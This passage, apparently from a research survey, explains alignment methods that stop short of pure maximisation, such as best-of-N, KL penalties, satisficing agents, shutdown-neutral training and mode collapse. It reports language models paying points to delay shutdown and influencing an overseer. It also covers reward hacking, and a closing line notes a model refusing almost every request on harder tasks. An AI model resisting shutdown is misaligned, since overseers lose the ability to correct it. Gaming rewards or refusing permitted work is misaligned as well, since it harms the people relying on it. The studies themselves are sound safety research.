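The exact probabilities appear in Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and G(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then

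p(y) = F(y)^N − G(y)^N,

provided that no two answers have the same score. On the four-option menu with N = 2, this gives A 44% of the time, B 31%, C 19% and D 6%. D wins when both draws produce it. So best-of-N forbids nothing that the reference model might say, however bad, though it makes bad answers rare as N grows. Its average value here is 8.78, compared with 9.75 for the quantiliser with q at 0.5. Both methods obey the same limit, so Taylor's theorem implies that best-of-2 could not have done better than the quantiliser.

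Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the reward model rates the answers, a best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 90% for N = 9. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead evaluates the method by its win rate under the true reward. Neither win rate measures the size of a failure, since a disastrous answer and a slightly worse one each count as one loss.

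### Paying a penalty for straying from the reference

Another method puts no limit on any single probability and charges the agent for its overall distance from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, ref) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/ref(y)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The agent chooses p to maximise

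Σ p(y)r(y) − β × KL(p, ref),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

The solution has a simple form. Define

p*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[p*(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(p, p*).

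The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, so p* is better than every other policy.

The table compares the three methods on the four-option menu, with equal reference probabilities:

| Method | A (10) | B (9.5) | C (7) | D (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Best of 2 | 44% | 31% | 19% | 6% |
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 32% | 30% | 24% | 14% |
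| KL penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.02% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The KL penalty makes some options more probable than others without dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. With β at 1, D has a probability of 0.02% and B has 37%, but the formula doesn't classify D as forbidden or B as permitted. Someone could call every option above 1% acceptable, but the method doesn't supply that threshold. The policy resembles a margin rule with a blurred cutoff, since reward differences much smaller than β hardly affect the probabilities and differences much larger than β almost determine the choice. The policy is also sensitive to the reference model. With β at 1, A's reward advantage of 3 over C multiplies its odds against C by about 20, so the two would be equally likely if the reference model favoured C by about 20 to 1.

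Whether an option is used at all and whether it is required come apart here too. All four have some probability, yet the distribution itself is required, just as it is for a quantiliser. (What training with a KL penalty does to real models is a question for experiments, since training only approximates p*.)

A KL penalty protects less well than a quantiliser against rare, badly misjudged actions. Suppose there is a fifth option, E, which the reference model would pick once in a million times and to which a faulty reward model gives a reward of 40. Always picking E gives a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. With β at 1, that penalty is much smaller than the 30 extra units of reward E offers over A, so the best policy picks E almost every time. A quantiliser with q at 0.5 picks it at most twice in a million, and so does best-of-2. Both use only the order of the rewards, so raising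 the highest reward further has no effect.

Best-of-N stays fairly close to the reference by the KL measure. Many papers gave its divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.6 for N = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar limits for other measures of distance.

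### When a better score means a worse answer

These methods exist because rewards are imperfect. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity of the problem depends on the errors, meaning the gaps between the measure and the true goal. If very large errors are not too rare, pushing the measure up can make the true outcome worse. But if the true outcome and the error are independent and both follow the same bell curve, half of any increase in the measure is real improvement on average.

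Best-of-N is especially prone to the winner's curse. Just as the highest bidder in an auction has probably overestimated the item's value, the highest-rated of many answers has probably had a lucky rating. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that as N grows, the average true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold, because beyond it the rating keeps improving while the answers get worse.

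A small example shows how early the peak can come. Suppose ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer is exactly as good as its rating, except that those in the top 1% exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth nothing. The average true value of the best of N is then N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1):

| N | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 9 or 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

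A quantiliser can still exploit the flaw. With q at 0.01 it would pick only worthless answers, while with q at 0.14 its answers would average 0.86. Randomising helps only if the range the quantiliser draws from includes many answers that don't exploit the flaw, so the designer has to know roughly where the flaw begins.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm looks for the best setting, but it needs some answers whose true quality is known. They also propose drawing a random number of answers, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the highest-rated one. If ratings are spread evenly, this method closely matches the KL-penalty policy, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average rating. It lets a developer change how hard to optimise without retraining the model.

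In practice, too, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as N grew when it applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its own method follows a principle of pessimism, which gives less weight to a high rating when little evidence supports it. With this method, accuracy kept improving as N increased.

It may also be possible to improve the measure. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write plausible but wrong steps in a mathematical argument, and a reward model to catch them. When the improved reward model guided a solver's sampling, average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier reward model. A better measure moves the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, but the developer still has to decide how strongly to optimise.

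### Settling for enough at the time of use

Soft best-of-N combines a limit on each answer with the KL penalty's gradual preference for higher rewards. It draws N answers and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. As N grows, its choices approach those of the KL-penalty policy, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Plain best-of-N does not approach that policy in general. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that for any finite N, the soft version stays closer to the reference model than the full KL-penalty policy does.

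In the example with E, stopping short of the ideal is an advantage. The method can return E only if it has drawn it, however large E's false reward is. With N at 100, it draws E in at most one run in ten thousand, whereas the full policy picks E almost always.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) applies the same exponential weighting to multi-step reasoning. The method keeps a group of partial solutions and steers them towards higher-reward answers as they grow, so a good reward model can help long before a solution is complete.

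An agent can also settle for a good enough option by drawing fewer samples. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats sampling answers like the house seller's search, with a penalty for each new answer. It sets the pass mark at a chosen percentile of the rewards that the model's own answers would get on the given prompt, because reward models give much higher scores on some prompts than on others and a fixed mark would not work. It gives every answer above the mark the same utility.

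The score is capped at the mark, so all answers above it tie and a maximiser may return any of them. A program that drew answers from the reference model until one passed the mark, then returned it, would also be a quantiliser, because it would sample from the top fraction of the model's answers. The same behaviour can therefore come from a maximiser with a capped score or from an agent that limits how far it departs from a trusted distribution.

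*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) makes the most explicit use of Simon's idea. Its method, SITAlign, balances several aims while a model writes. It maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while requiring each of the other rewards to reach a threshold on average. Chehade and colleagues first checked whether a threshold made sense for harmlessness. A reward model scored answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so there was little to gain from higher scores.

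SITAlign works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. It takes the ten next tokens that the baseline model considers most likely.
2. For each token, it estimates how the finished answer would score on every reward by sampling ways to continue.
3. It works out how much weight each secondary reward needs to reach its threshold. A reward that already passes gets no weight.
4. It multiplies each token's baseline probability by the exponential of the weighted scores, divided by β.

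The third step makes SITAlign different from an ordinary weighted sum, in which someone has to fix the weights in advance. Computing an exact solution would be too slow, so SITAlign uses an approximate one, and Chehade and colleagues prove limits on how far it can fall short of the exact one.

They compared SITAlign with a leading method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers won or tied against a baseline model's. With harmlessness held to a 50% win-or-tie rate, SITAlign improved the rate for helpfulness by 22.3%. When humour was the secondary aim, the improvement was about 10%. The weighted method did better on the secondary aims, as expected, since it keeps pushing them up. So the results favour SITAlign only if the thresholds mark what is enough. Raising the harmlessness threshold made answers somewhat more harmless at first and then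 had little effect, while helpfulness fell.

SITAlign's thresholds apply to averages, so they have the same loophole as Miura's thresholds for the tablets. If half the possible answers scored −2 and half scored −22, the average would be −12, which meets the threshold, though many of the answers scoring −22 might be harmful.

SITAlign also doesn't leave the model free to choose among good answers. Its thresholds only narrow the options, and the system then maximises the main reward, as in the two-stage rules for single choices. Because of the KL penalty, the exact problem has a single best distribution at each step. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether such thresholds would reduce over-optimisation. The thresholds might reduce it for harmlessness, since the system stops pushing that score up once the average is high enough, but the system still maximises the helpfulness score, limited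 only by the KL penalty.

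## Experiments with simulated agents designed not to maximise

SITAlign sets thresholds for some scores but still maximises another. Other researchers have built agents meant not to maximise any score. They mostly test these agents in simulated worlds small enough that the best possible result is easy to calculate.

### Learners that stop exploring at a target

Imagine a row of slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out 1. A learner that always plays the machine with the best average so far can get stuck on a poor one, because a better machine had an unlucky start. It therefore has to explore. The learner in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* gives each machine a score,

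S = n × (E − R),

where n is the number of times it has played the machine, E is the machine's average payout so far and R is the aspiration level. It always plays the machine with the highest score.

Suppose machine X has averaged 0.4 over ten plays and machine Y has averaged 0.5 over two. If R is 0.7, neither is good enough. X scores −3 and Y scores −0.4, so the learner tries Y, which it knows less about. If R is 0.3, both are good enough. X now scores 1 and Y scores 0.4, so the learner stays with X, which has the lower average but the longer record. The method is called risk-sensitive satisficing because the learner takes chances only when dissatisfied.

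A payout raises a machine's score by 1 − R, and a play without one lowers it by R. If the machine's true chance of paying out is p, each play changes its score on average by

p(1 − R) − (1 − p)R = p − R.

An unsatisfactory machine's score drifts down until the learner leaves it, while a satisfactory machine's score drifts up. The paper proves that, if any machine is satisfactory, the learner eventually plays only satisfactory ones.

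A second result concerns regret, the number of payouts a learner can expect to lose compared with playing the best machine from the start. For a learner with no advance information, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays. But if R is midway between the best and second-best machines' chances of paying out, the regret of the paper's learner never exceeds a fixed limit. The paper's formula gives a limit of about 50 payouts for chances of 0.51 and 0.49, and about 500 for 0.501 and 0.499. The proof relies on some approximations, but average regret stayed below the limit in simulations. With 100 machines, the learner also found the best one faster than the methods it was compared with, including the standard satisficer.

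However, if the level lies between the two best machines, only one machine passes, so playing it is required and the learner is a maximiser with a useful hint. Suppose instead that three machines have success chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With R at 0.7, the learner may settle on the second machine and lose an average of 0.1 per play for ever. With R at 1, no machine is good enough, and each machine's score is minus its number of failures. The learner always plays the machine that has failed least, so it ends up playing the three about 61%, 30% and 9% of the time. It therefore varies its choices most when no machine is acceptable, and settles on one even when two are acceptable.

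Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, extend the method to choices that depend on circumstances, such as which car advertisement to show a particular user. They report that their version explored less and ran faster than existing methods. They think it would suit tasks with few chances to experiment, such as clinical trials, and a business could use its own sales target as the aspiration level. But the level is the same in all circumstances, so it could be too easy to reach for some users and too hard for others.

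Language-model agents don't reliably stop at a good enough result, even when told that continuing uses more computing. *SimulCost* (2026) tests them on running physics simulations, where finer settings take more computing. Experts who read the agents' reasoning found that some reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the best one, although their instructions said that every attempt added to the computing total. Others chose settings far finer than the task needed. Some made the opposite mistake, accepting the first result that passed and missing ways to get it with less computing. These results don't show that the agents were maximisers, because an agent that correctly maximised accuracy minus a penalty for computing would also have stopped in time.

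An agent that holds a quantity at a set level may still be maximising. For example, an agent that loses a point for every degree a room departs from 20°C will keep the room at 20°C to get the highest score.

### Aiming for a total inside a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a set of acceptable totals, which can cover several quantities, and no score to maximise. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most 1 euro each. The agent already has a model of how its actions affect the world, and it plans so that its average totals fall inside the set.

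In a simple example with one quantity, an agent has two days to gather firewood and can bring back 0, 5 or 10 logs a day. Its expected total should be between 8 and 12. The agent first works out the lowest and highest totals it can still reach after each action. If it gathers 5 logs on the first day, it can finish with 5 to 15. This range contains the target, so the agent aims for 3 to 7 more logs on the second day.

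If the agent gathers 10 logs on the first day, it can only finish with 10 to 20, so it shifts the target for that action up to 10–14. It makes up for this by giving some probability to a smaller load. If it gathers nothing, it can only finish with 0 to 10, so it shifts the target for that action down to 6–10. If the agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the targets average 8–12 again.

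Chance events need a similar adjustment. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can still collect 0 to 10, or to one where it can collect 10 to 30. On average, it can collect between 5 and 20. A target of 11 is 40% of the way up that range, so the agent aims 40% of the way up the range in whichever state it reaches. Its new target is 4 in the first state and 18 in the second, which average 11. If the target is a range, the agent moves the midpoint in the same way and shrinks the range if it no longer fits.

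Dima and colleagues prove that the average total always lies in the original set if the set was within reach and the model is accurate. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states in which the agent never returns to a state it has left. Planning stays manageable because the agent doesn't calculate everything it could achieve. When there are two quantities, it finds three policies whose average totals form a triangle around a point in the target set, and keeps its later targets inside the corresponding triangles.

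The guarantee concerns averages, so it has the same loophole as Miura's thresholds for the tablets. On the second day, the agent could choose at random between 10 logs and none, and finish with 15 or 5, both outside the target range. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep variation in the total low.

The target leaves many choices open, so designers can use safety criteria to decide which action the agent proposes at each step. The agent may propose any action, and the algorithm gives that action as much probability as the target allows and uses other actions to compensate. One criterion favours actions that people or other agents usually take in similar tasks. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried.

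Suppose one action would let the agent steer the world to any of eight outcomes, and another to only two. The actions' disordering potentials are log 8 and log 2. Dima and colleagues recommend choosing between actions at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as disordering potential rises. At one setting of this rule, the agent would be four times as likely to propose the second action as the first. They advise against always choosing the action with the lowest disordering potential, because the safety criterion would then become another objective to optimise, with the usual unintended consequences.

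This design also changes Armstrong's argument about threshold agents. If the top of the target range is the highest possible total, the agent starts out as a threshold agent, and maximising is permissible. But its targets move and shrink, and if a later one excludes the maximum, maximising is forbidden from then on. With a single quantity, though, the agent must work out how to maximise and minimise the total to find the range between them. It therefore has a complete plan for maximising, which the algorithm uses only to set limits and to compensate for other actions.

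The tests so far have been narrow. Dima and colleagues ran their search for suitable policies in random artificial worlds with two actions at each step, and the search time seemed to grow only in proportion to the number of quantities. Early experiments on a single quantity, using a version that learns from experience, also looked promising. These experiments tested whether the method was practical, not whether the safety criteria prevented harm.

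### A reward for varying the length of a run

Thornley proposes addressing the shutdown problem with agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner or later. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train such agents on a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The agent can reach the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long one, so an agent trained in the usual way presses the button almost every time.

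To change this, they put the runs into groups of 64 and made the reward fall each time the agent repeated a run length within a group. The reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is the number of earlier runs in the group with the same length, i is the position of the current run in the group, k is the number of possible lengths and c is the value of the coin. The number m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, so dividing by it makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at the outset. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, and they set it at 0.9.

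A group of just two runs shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose the agent always collects the best coin it can reach. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5, or 0.949, if it has the same length as the first, and 0.9^(−0.5), or 1.054, if it has the other length. An agent that picks the long run with probability p picks two different lengths with probability 2p(1 − p), so its expected total is

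1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

This is highest when p is 0.5, at about 2.001. An agent that remembered its first run could earn 2.054 by always switching, so the training hides earlier runs from the agent. An even random choice is then the best it can do. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in general, any policy that maximises the reward chooses all the available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each.

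So these agents still maximise a reward, but the reward is designed to be highest for varied behaviour. On any single run, pressing the button and leaving it alone are both permissible. But a policy that pressed it 60% of the time would score lower than one that pressed it half the time, so the even split is required, just as a quantiliser's probabilities are.

### What the agents learned

Thornley and colleagues use two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of run it chose:

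Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average collected in runs of length l) / (most possible in runs of length l),

where P(l) is the probability of choosing length l. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

The first agents were trained and tested on the same grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others with new layouts.

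| Test | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same grid | ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Same grid | varied lengths | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New grids, PPO | ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| New grids, PPO | varied lengths | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New grids, A2C | ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| New grids, A2C | varied lengths | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The agents with the unusual reward scored higher on both measures on new grids, although ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice kept the agents with the unusual reward from learning quirks of particular layouts.

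Usefulness does not count the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run, which are the safety tax that Thorstad objects to. On the first grid, an agent that always collects the 3 and one that collects the 2 or the 3 equally often can both have a perfect score. Thorstad compares the reasoning behind this measure to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you would be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should keep it. This argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely, and Usefulness similarly does not account for the agent's influence on how long it runs.

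In a complicated task, a designer may not know the most that an agent could achieve, and so may not know what to divide by. Thornley and colleagues therefore removed the division in another grid, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A rough estimate might therefore be enough, although an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time. If the rewards differ by more than this, they suggest lowering λ, which strengthens the penalty for repetition.

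### Paying to avoid shutdown

Wentworth's worry about agents that leave shutdown to chance applies to these agents too. Thornley and colleagues argue that they would not randomly resist shutdown, because resisting normally means giving something up, and someone happy to settle a question by tossing a coin has no reason to pay to bias it.

A later online account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes tests of this idea on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long one. On new kinds of task, the models gave the long run average probabilities of 49% and 50%, down from 99.5% and 79% before training. They almost never favoured a bad option.

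The researchers then gave the agents 500 problems in which they could give up points to make a longer run more likely. Suppose a short run scores 4, a long run scores 10 and the two are equally likely, for an average of 7. By giving up 1 point, the agent can raise the chance of a long run to 90%. Its average rises to 8.4, but it scores 1 point less whichever run it gets. An agent that maximises its average score would give up the point, and an agent with no preference about run length would not.

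| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Problems where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53%, then 0% |

If training had only made the models more random, their probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Qwen's went well past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it, which supports the argument about the coin. Still, a model that sampled its answers from these probabilities would pay to delay shutdown at least about a quarter of the time. An earlier test by Cullen and colleagues was less informative. After training, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time, down from 91%, but tossing a coin would produce about the same rate.

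In further tests where influencing shutdown improved the score for both run lengths, Qwen favoured doing so, as the theory predicts, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may partly have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, whatever the scores. That mistake could be good for safety, but the training was meant to produce a lack of preference.

Even an agent that had learned the intended pattern might build other agents if doing so helped it in runs of every length. A participant in the online discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* conceded this, but pointed out that exact copies would share the agent's neutrality and that the agent would not use extra resources to hide them.

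Cullen and colleagues also acknowledge that making neutrality robust might be as hard as giving an agent the right values. They expect it to be easier, because the rule is simple and trainers can see exactly how long each run lasted, but they have not yet tested this.

In these experiments, an agent lacks a preference between options if it chooses between them at random. By that definition, the agents on the grids have almost no preference between run lengths, which shows that training can produce this behaviour. But an agent that wanted only the reward would behave the same way as long as it couldn't see its earlier runs. If it found a record of them, it would start to alternate between run lengths. An agent on a grid of 25 squares can't look for such a record, rewrite itself or build a successor, so success there is little evidence that the behaviour would last in a system that could do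 these things.

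## Experiments and measurements on language models trained by reward

The agents on the grids varied their behaviour because doing so earned the most reward. Language models usually train without this incentive. A pass-or-fail reward scores all correct answers equally, so a model can maximise it by giving any of them, but training tends to make the model keep giving the same one.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that different mixtures of correct answers also tie, because a model earns the highest possible average reward whenever it gives only correct answers, however it divides its probability among them. Repeating one correct answer forever scores the same as using a hundred equally often. A pass-or-fail reward therefore leaves the probabilities open, whereas a quantiliser has to use particular ones.

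The loss of variety shows up when a model gets several attempts. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, to write database queries. One of their methods was GRPO, which draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After this training, the model's most likely query was right for 58.5% of the test questions, up from 42.4%, but the share of questions it answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts fell from 75.0% to 67.7%.

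### Why the tie does not stay balanced

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the narrowing with a simplified model of training. The policy gives each answer i a score zᵢ, and the answer's probability pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ). Training moves each score in proportion to how much raising it would increase the average reward. Raising zᵢ takes probability from the other answers and gives it to answer i, which helps if answer i's reward rᵢ is above the current average. It also moves more probability if answer i is already common. The score therefore changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where

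aᵢ = rᵢ − Σ pₖrₖ

is the answer's reward minus the average reward. Since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals zᵢ − zⱼ, the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Suppose a model can give three answers, X, Y and Z, and only Z is wrong. The average reward is 0.8.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Rate of change of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
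| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 |

X and Y are equally good, but the model already gives X more often, so X's lead over Y grows at a rate of 0.04. X's share then grows faster as it gets larger.

An early lead can even favour an inferior answer. Suppose X, Y and Z have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average reward is 0.74, so X's score rises at 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and Y's at 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. Y gains on X although X is better. (Sinha and colleagues summarise their result by saying that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, but here it moves the other way.)

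If the updates stay exact, Y's lead over X doesn't last. Under the equation, it grows from 3 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, then shrinks. As Z becomes rare, the average reward rises above 0.9, and from then on training makes Y less likely and X more likely. Real training estimates its updates from samples, though, so X could become too rare to be sampled before this happens.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

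Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, whatever the method of exploration, regularisation or optimisation. Their equation does not support so strong a claim.

Suppose answers X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all earn 1. The average reward is then 1, so each answer's reward minus the average is 0, and the exact update leaves the probabilities unchanged. Sinha and colleagues argue that the more likely answer gets a larger update even when rewards are equal, but this is true only if some other answer earns less.

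So wrong answers drive the narrowing, and training makes them rarer. In the example in the table, X starts with a lead of 5 to 3 over Y. By the time Z's probability has fallen to 1%, X leads by about 3.75 to 1, and the model still gives Y about 21% of the time. Reducing Z to 0.01% takes more than 80 times as long and leaves Y with about 3.5%. In the limit, X's probability approaches 100%, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* for any correct answer that starts with a strict lead. But in this idealised model, a run that stopped at 99% accuracy would leave both correct answers in regular use.

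The result also depends on how training adjusts the scores, because the factor pᵢ comes from ordinary gradient steps. Under another standard rule, the natural gradient, each score moves at the rate aᵢ, so the log-ratio changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ. X and Y would then keep their ratio of 5 to 3 however long training lasted.

Real training is less likely to restore a good answer that has become rare by chance, because it learns only from the answers it samples. If it samples 16 answers to each problem, a correct answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of these groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than 2%. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to an answer's score also shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes rare.

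Sinha and colleagues used GRPO, with a bonus for varied behaviour, to train an agent on a grid. The agent could reach either of two goals for the same reward, one by 35 routes and the other by 7. It found both goals early in training, but by the end it went to the goal with 35 routes nearly every time. Having more routes gave that goal an early advantage unrelated to its value.

### What a KL penalty preserves

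A common safeguard is the KL penalty, with the original model as the reference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula for the best policy under this penalty to compare any two answers:

pᵢ/pⱼ = (refᵢ/refⱼ) × exp((rᵢ − rⱼ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty.

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 for any β, and they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. X and Y stay at 5 to 3. If the reference model gave one correct answer a hundred times less often than another, that answer stays a hundred times rarer. If the rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. With β at 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that a model which concentrates on one answer may be optimising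 its objective correctly.

This explanation differs from that of Sinha and colleagues, in which training itself widens the gap in probability between equally good answers. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy only preserves the gap already in the reference model. The penalty therefore protects variety if the reference model's answers were varied, but it doesn't help a good answer that the reference model hardly ever gave. Juneja and colleagues prove that the ideal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and they take this to rule out collapse. The proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero, so an answer could still be too rare to be of practical use, appearing, for example, once in a billion attempts.

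Dymetman shows why a real model may not come close to the ideal. As the penalty weight β approaches 0, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In one example, the reference model gives three correct answers with probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong answers with 25% each, so the ideal policy gives the correct answers with probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. Dymetman compares an imperfect policy that nearly keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time with one that is wrong only 2% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher. If a model cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, a developer who weakens the penalty to gain accuracy may therefore lose variety.

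### Counting different correct answers

To measure the narrowing, researchers have to decide when two correct answers are different. Comparing the wording would count trivial rephrasings as different answers, and asking another model to judge would make the result depend on that model. In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues released ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program can check whether an answer is correct and identify its solution mode, meaning which of the possible correct answers it is.

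| Task | What the model must produce | What makes two answers different | Average number of known solution modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Colours for the blank points of a network, with no two linked points alike | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target from given numbers | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | The factors it returns | 229 |
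| MathIR | Steps that solve an equation | The equations along the way | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A snack that meets nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

These averages are for the easiest of five levels of difficulty. Each level of each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems.

Counting the different correct answers in a fixed number of attempts would favour accurate models, since they produce more correct answers to count. ModeBench instead measures the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. If q_c is the share of correct answers that belong to solution mode c, this pairwise diversity is

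D = 1 − Σ q_c².

The effective number of modes is 1/(1 − D), which equals the actual number of modes when the model uses them all equally. A model that splits its correct answers evenly between two modes has a D of 0.5 and 2 effective modes. With a 90–10 split, D is 0.18 and the effective number is 1.22, so a rarely used mode adds little to the count.

### How training changed the mix

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the five tasks with GRPO and two related methods, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL. They ran each of the 15 combinations five times. On average, pairwise diversity fell in 14 of them. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

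Smaller models lost variety too. The number of extra solution modes, beyond the first, that each model found in eight attempts fell by 98–99% in the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and by 42–72% in models with 1 billion and 3 billion. This could happen without a loss of accuracy.

Neither longer training nor more answers per problem restored the variety. After ordinary training with Dr. GRPO, the smallest model had an average D of 0.004. Extending the training by half raised it only to 0.013, and drawing 24 answers to each problem instead of 16 raised it only to 0.008.

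The zero update also occurred in practice. Dr. GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and in the smallest model's Python runs only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. All five runs ended with the model repeating one exact string for each problem. A model that has settled on one answer can thus keep giving it without any reward reinforcing it, because no update changes the model's behaviour.

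### Seven frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models without training them further, drawing eight answers to each problem on the three easiest levels. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than the ones in the table.

| Model | Pairwise diversity | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.320 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.302 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.264 | 1.36 |
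| Grok 4.3 | 0.239 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.226 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.215 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.142 | 1.17 |

All seven have fewer than 1.5 effective modes. D'Aliberti and colleagues compare this with "up to 355 unique solutions", but the two numbers come from different measurements. 355 is the average number of solutions to the third-level Python problems. The averages in the table cover 13 of the 15 combinations of task and level. They evidently leave out the two harder Python levels, where Claude Opus 5 refused almost every request.

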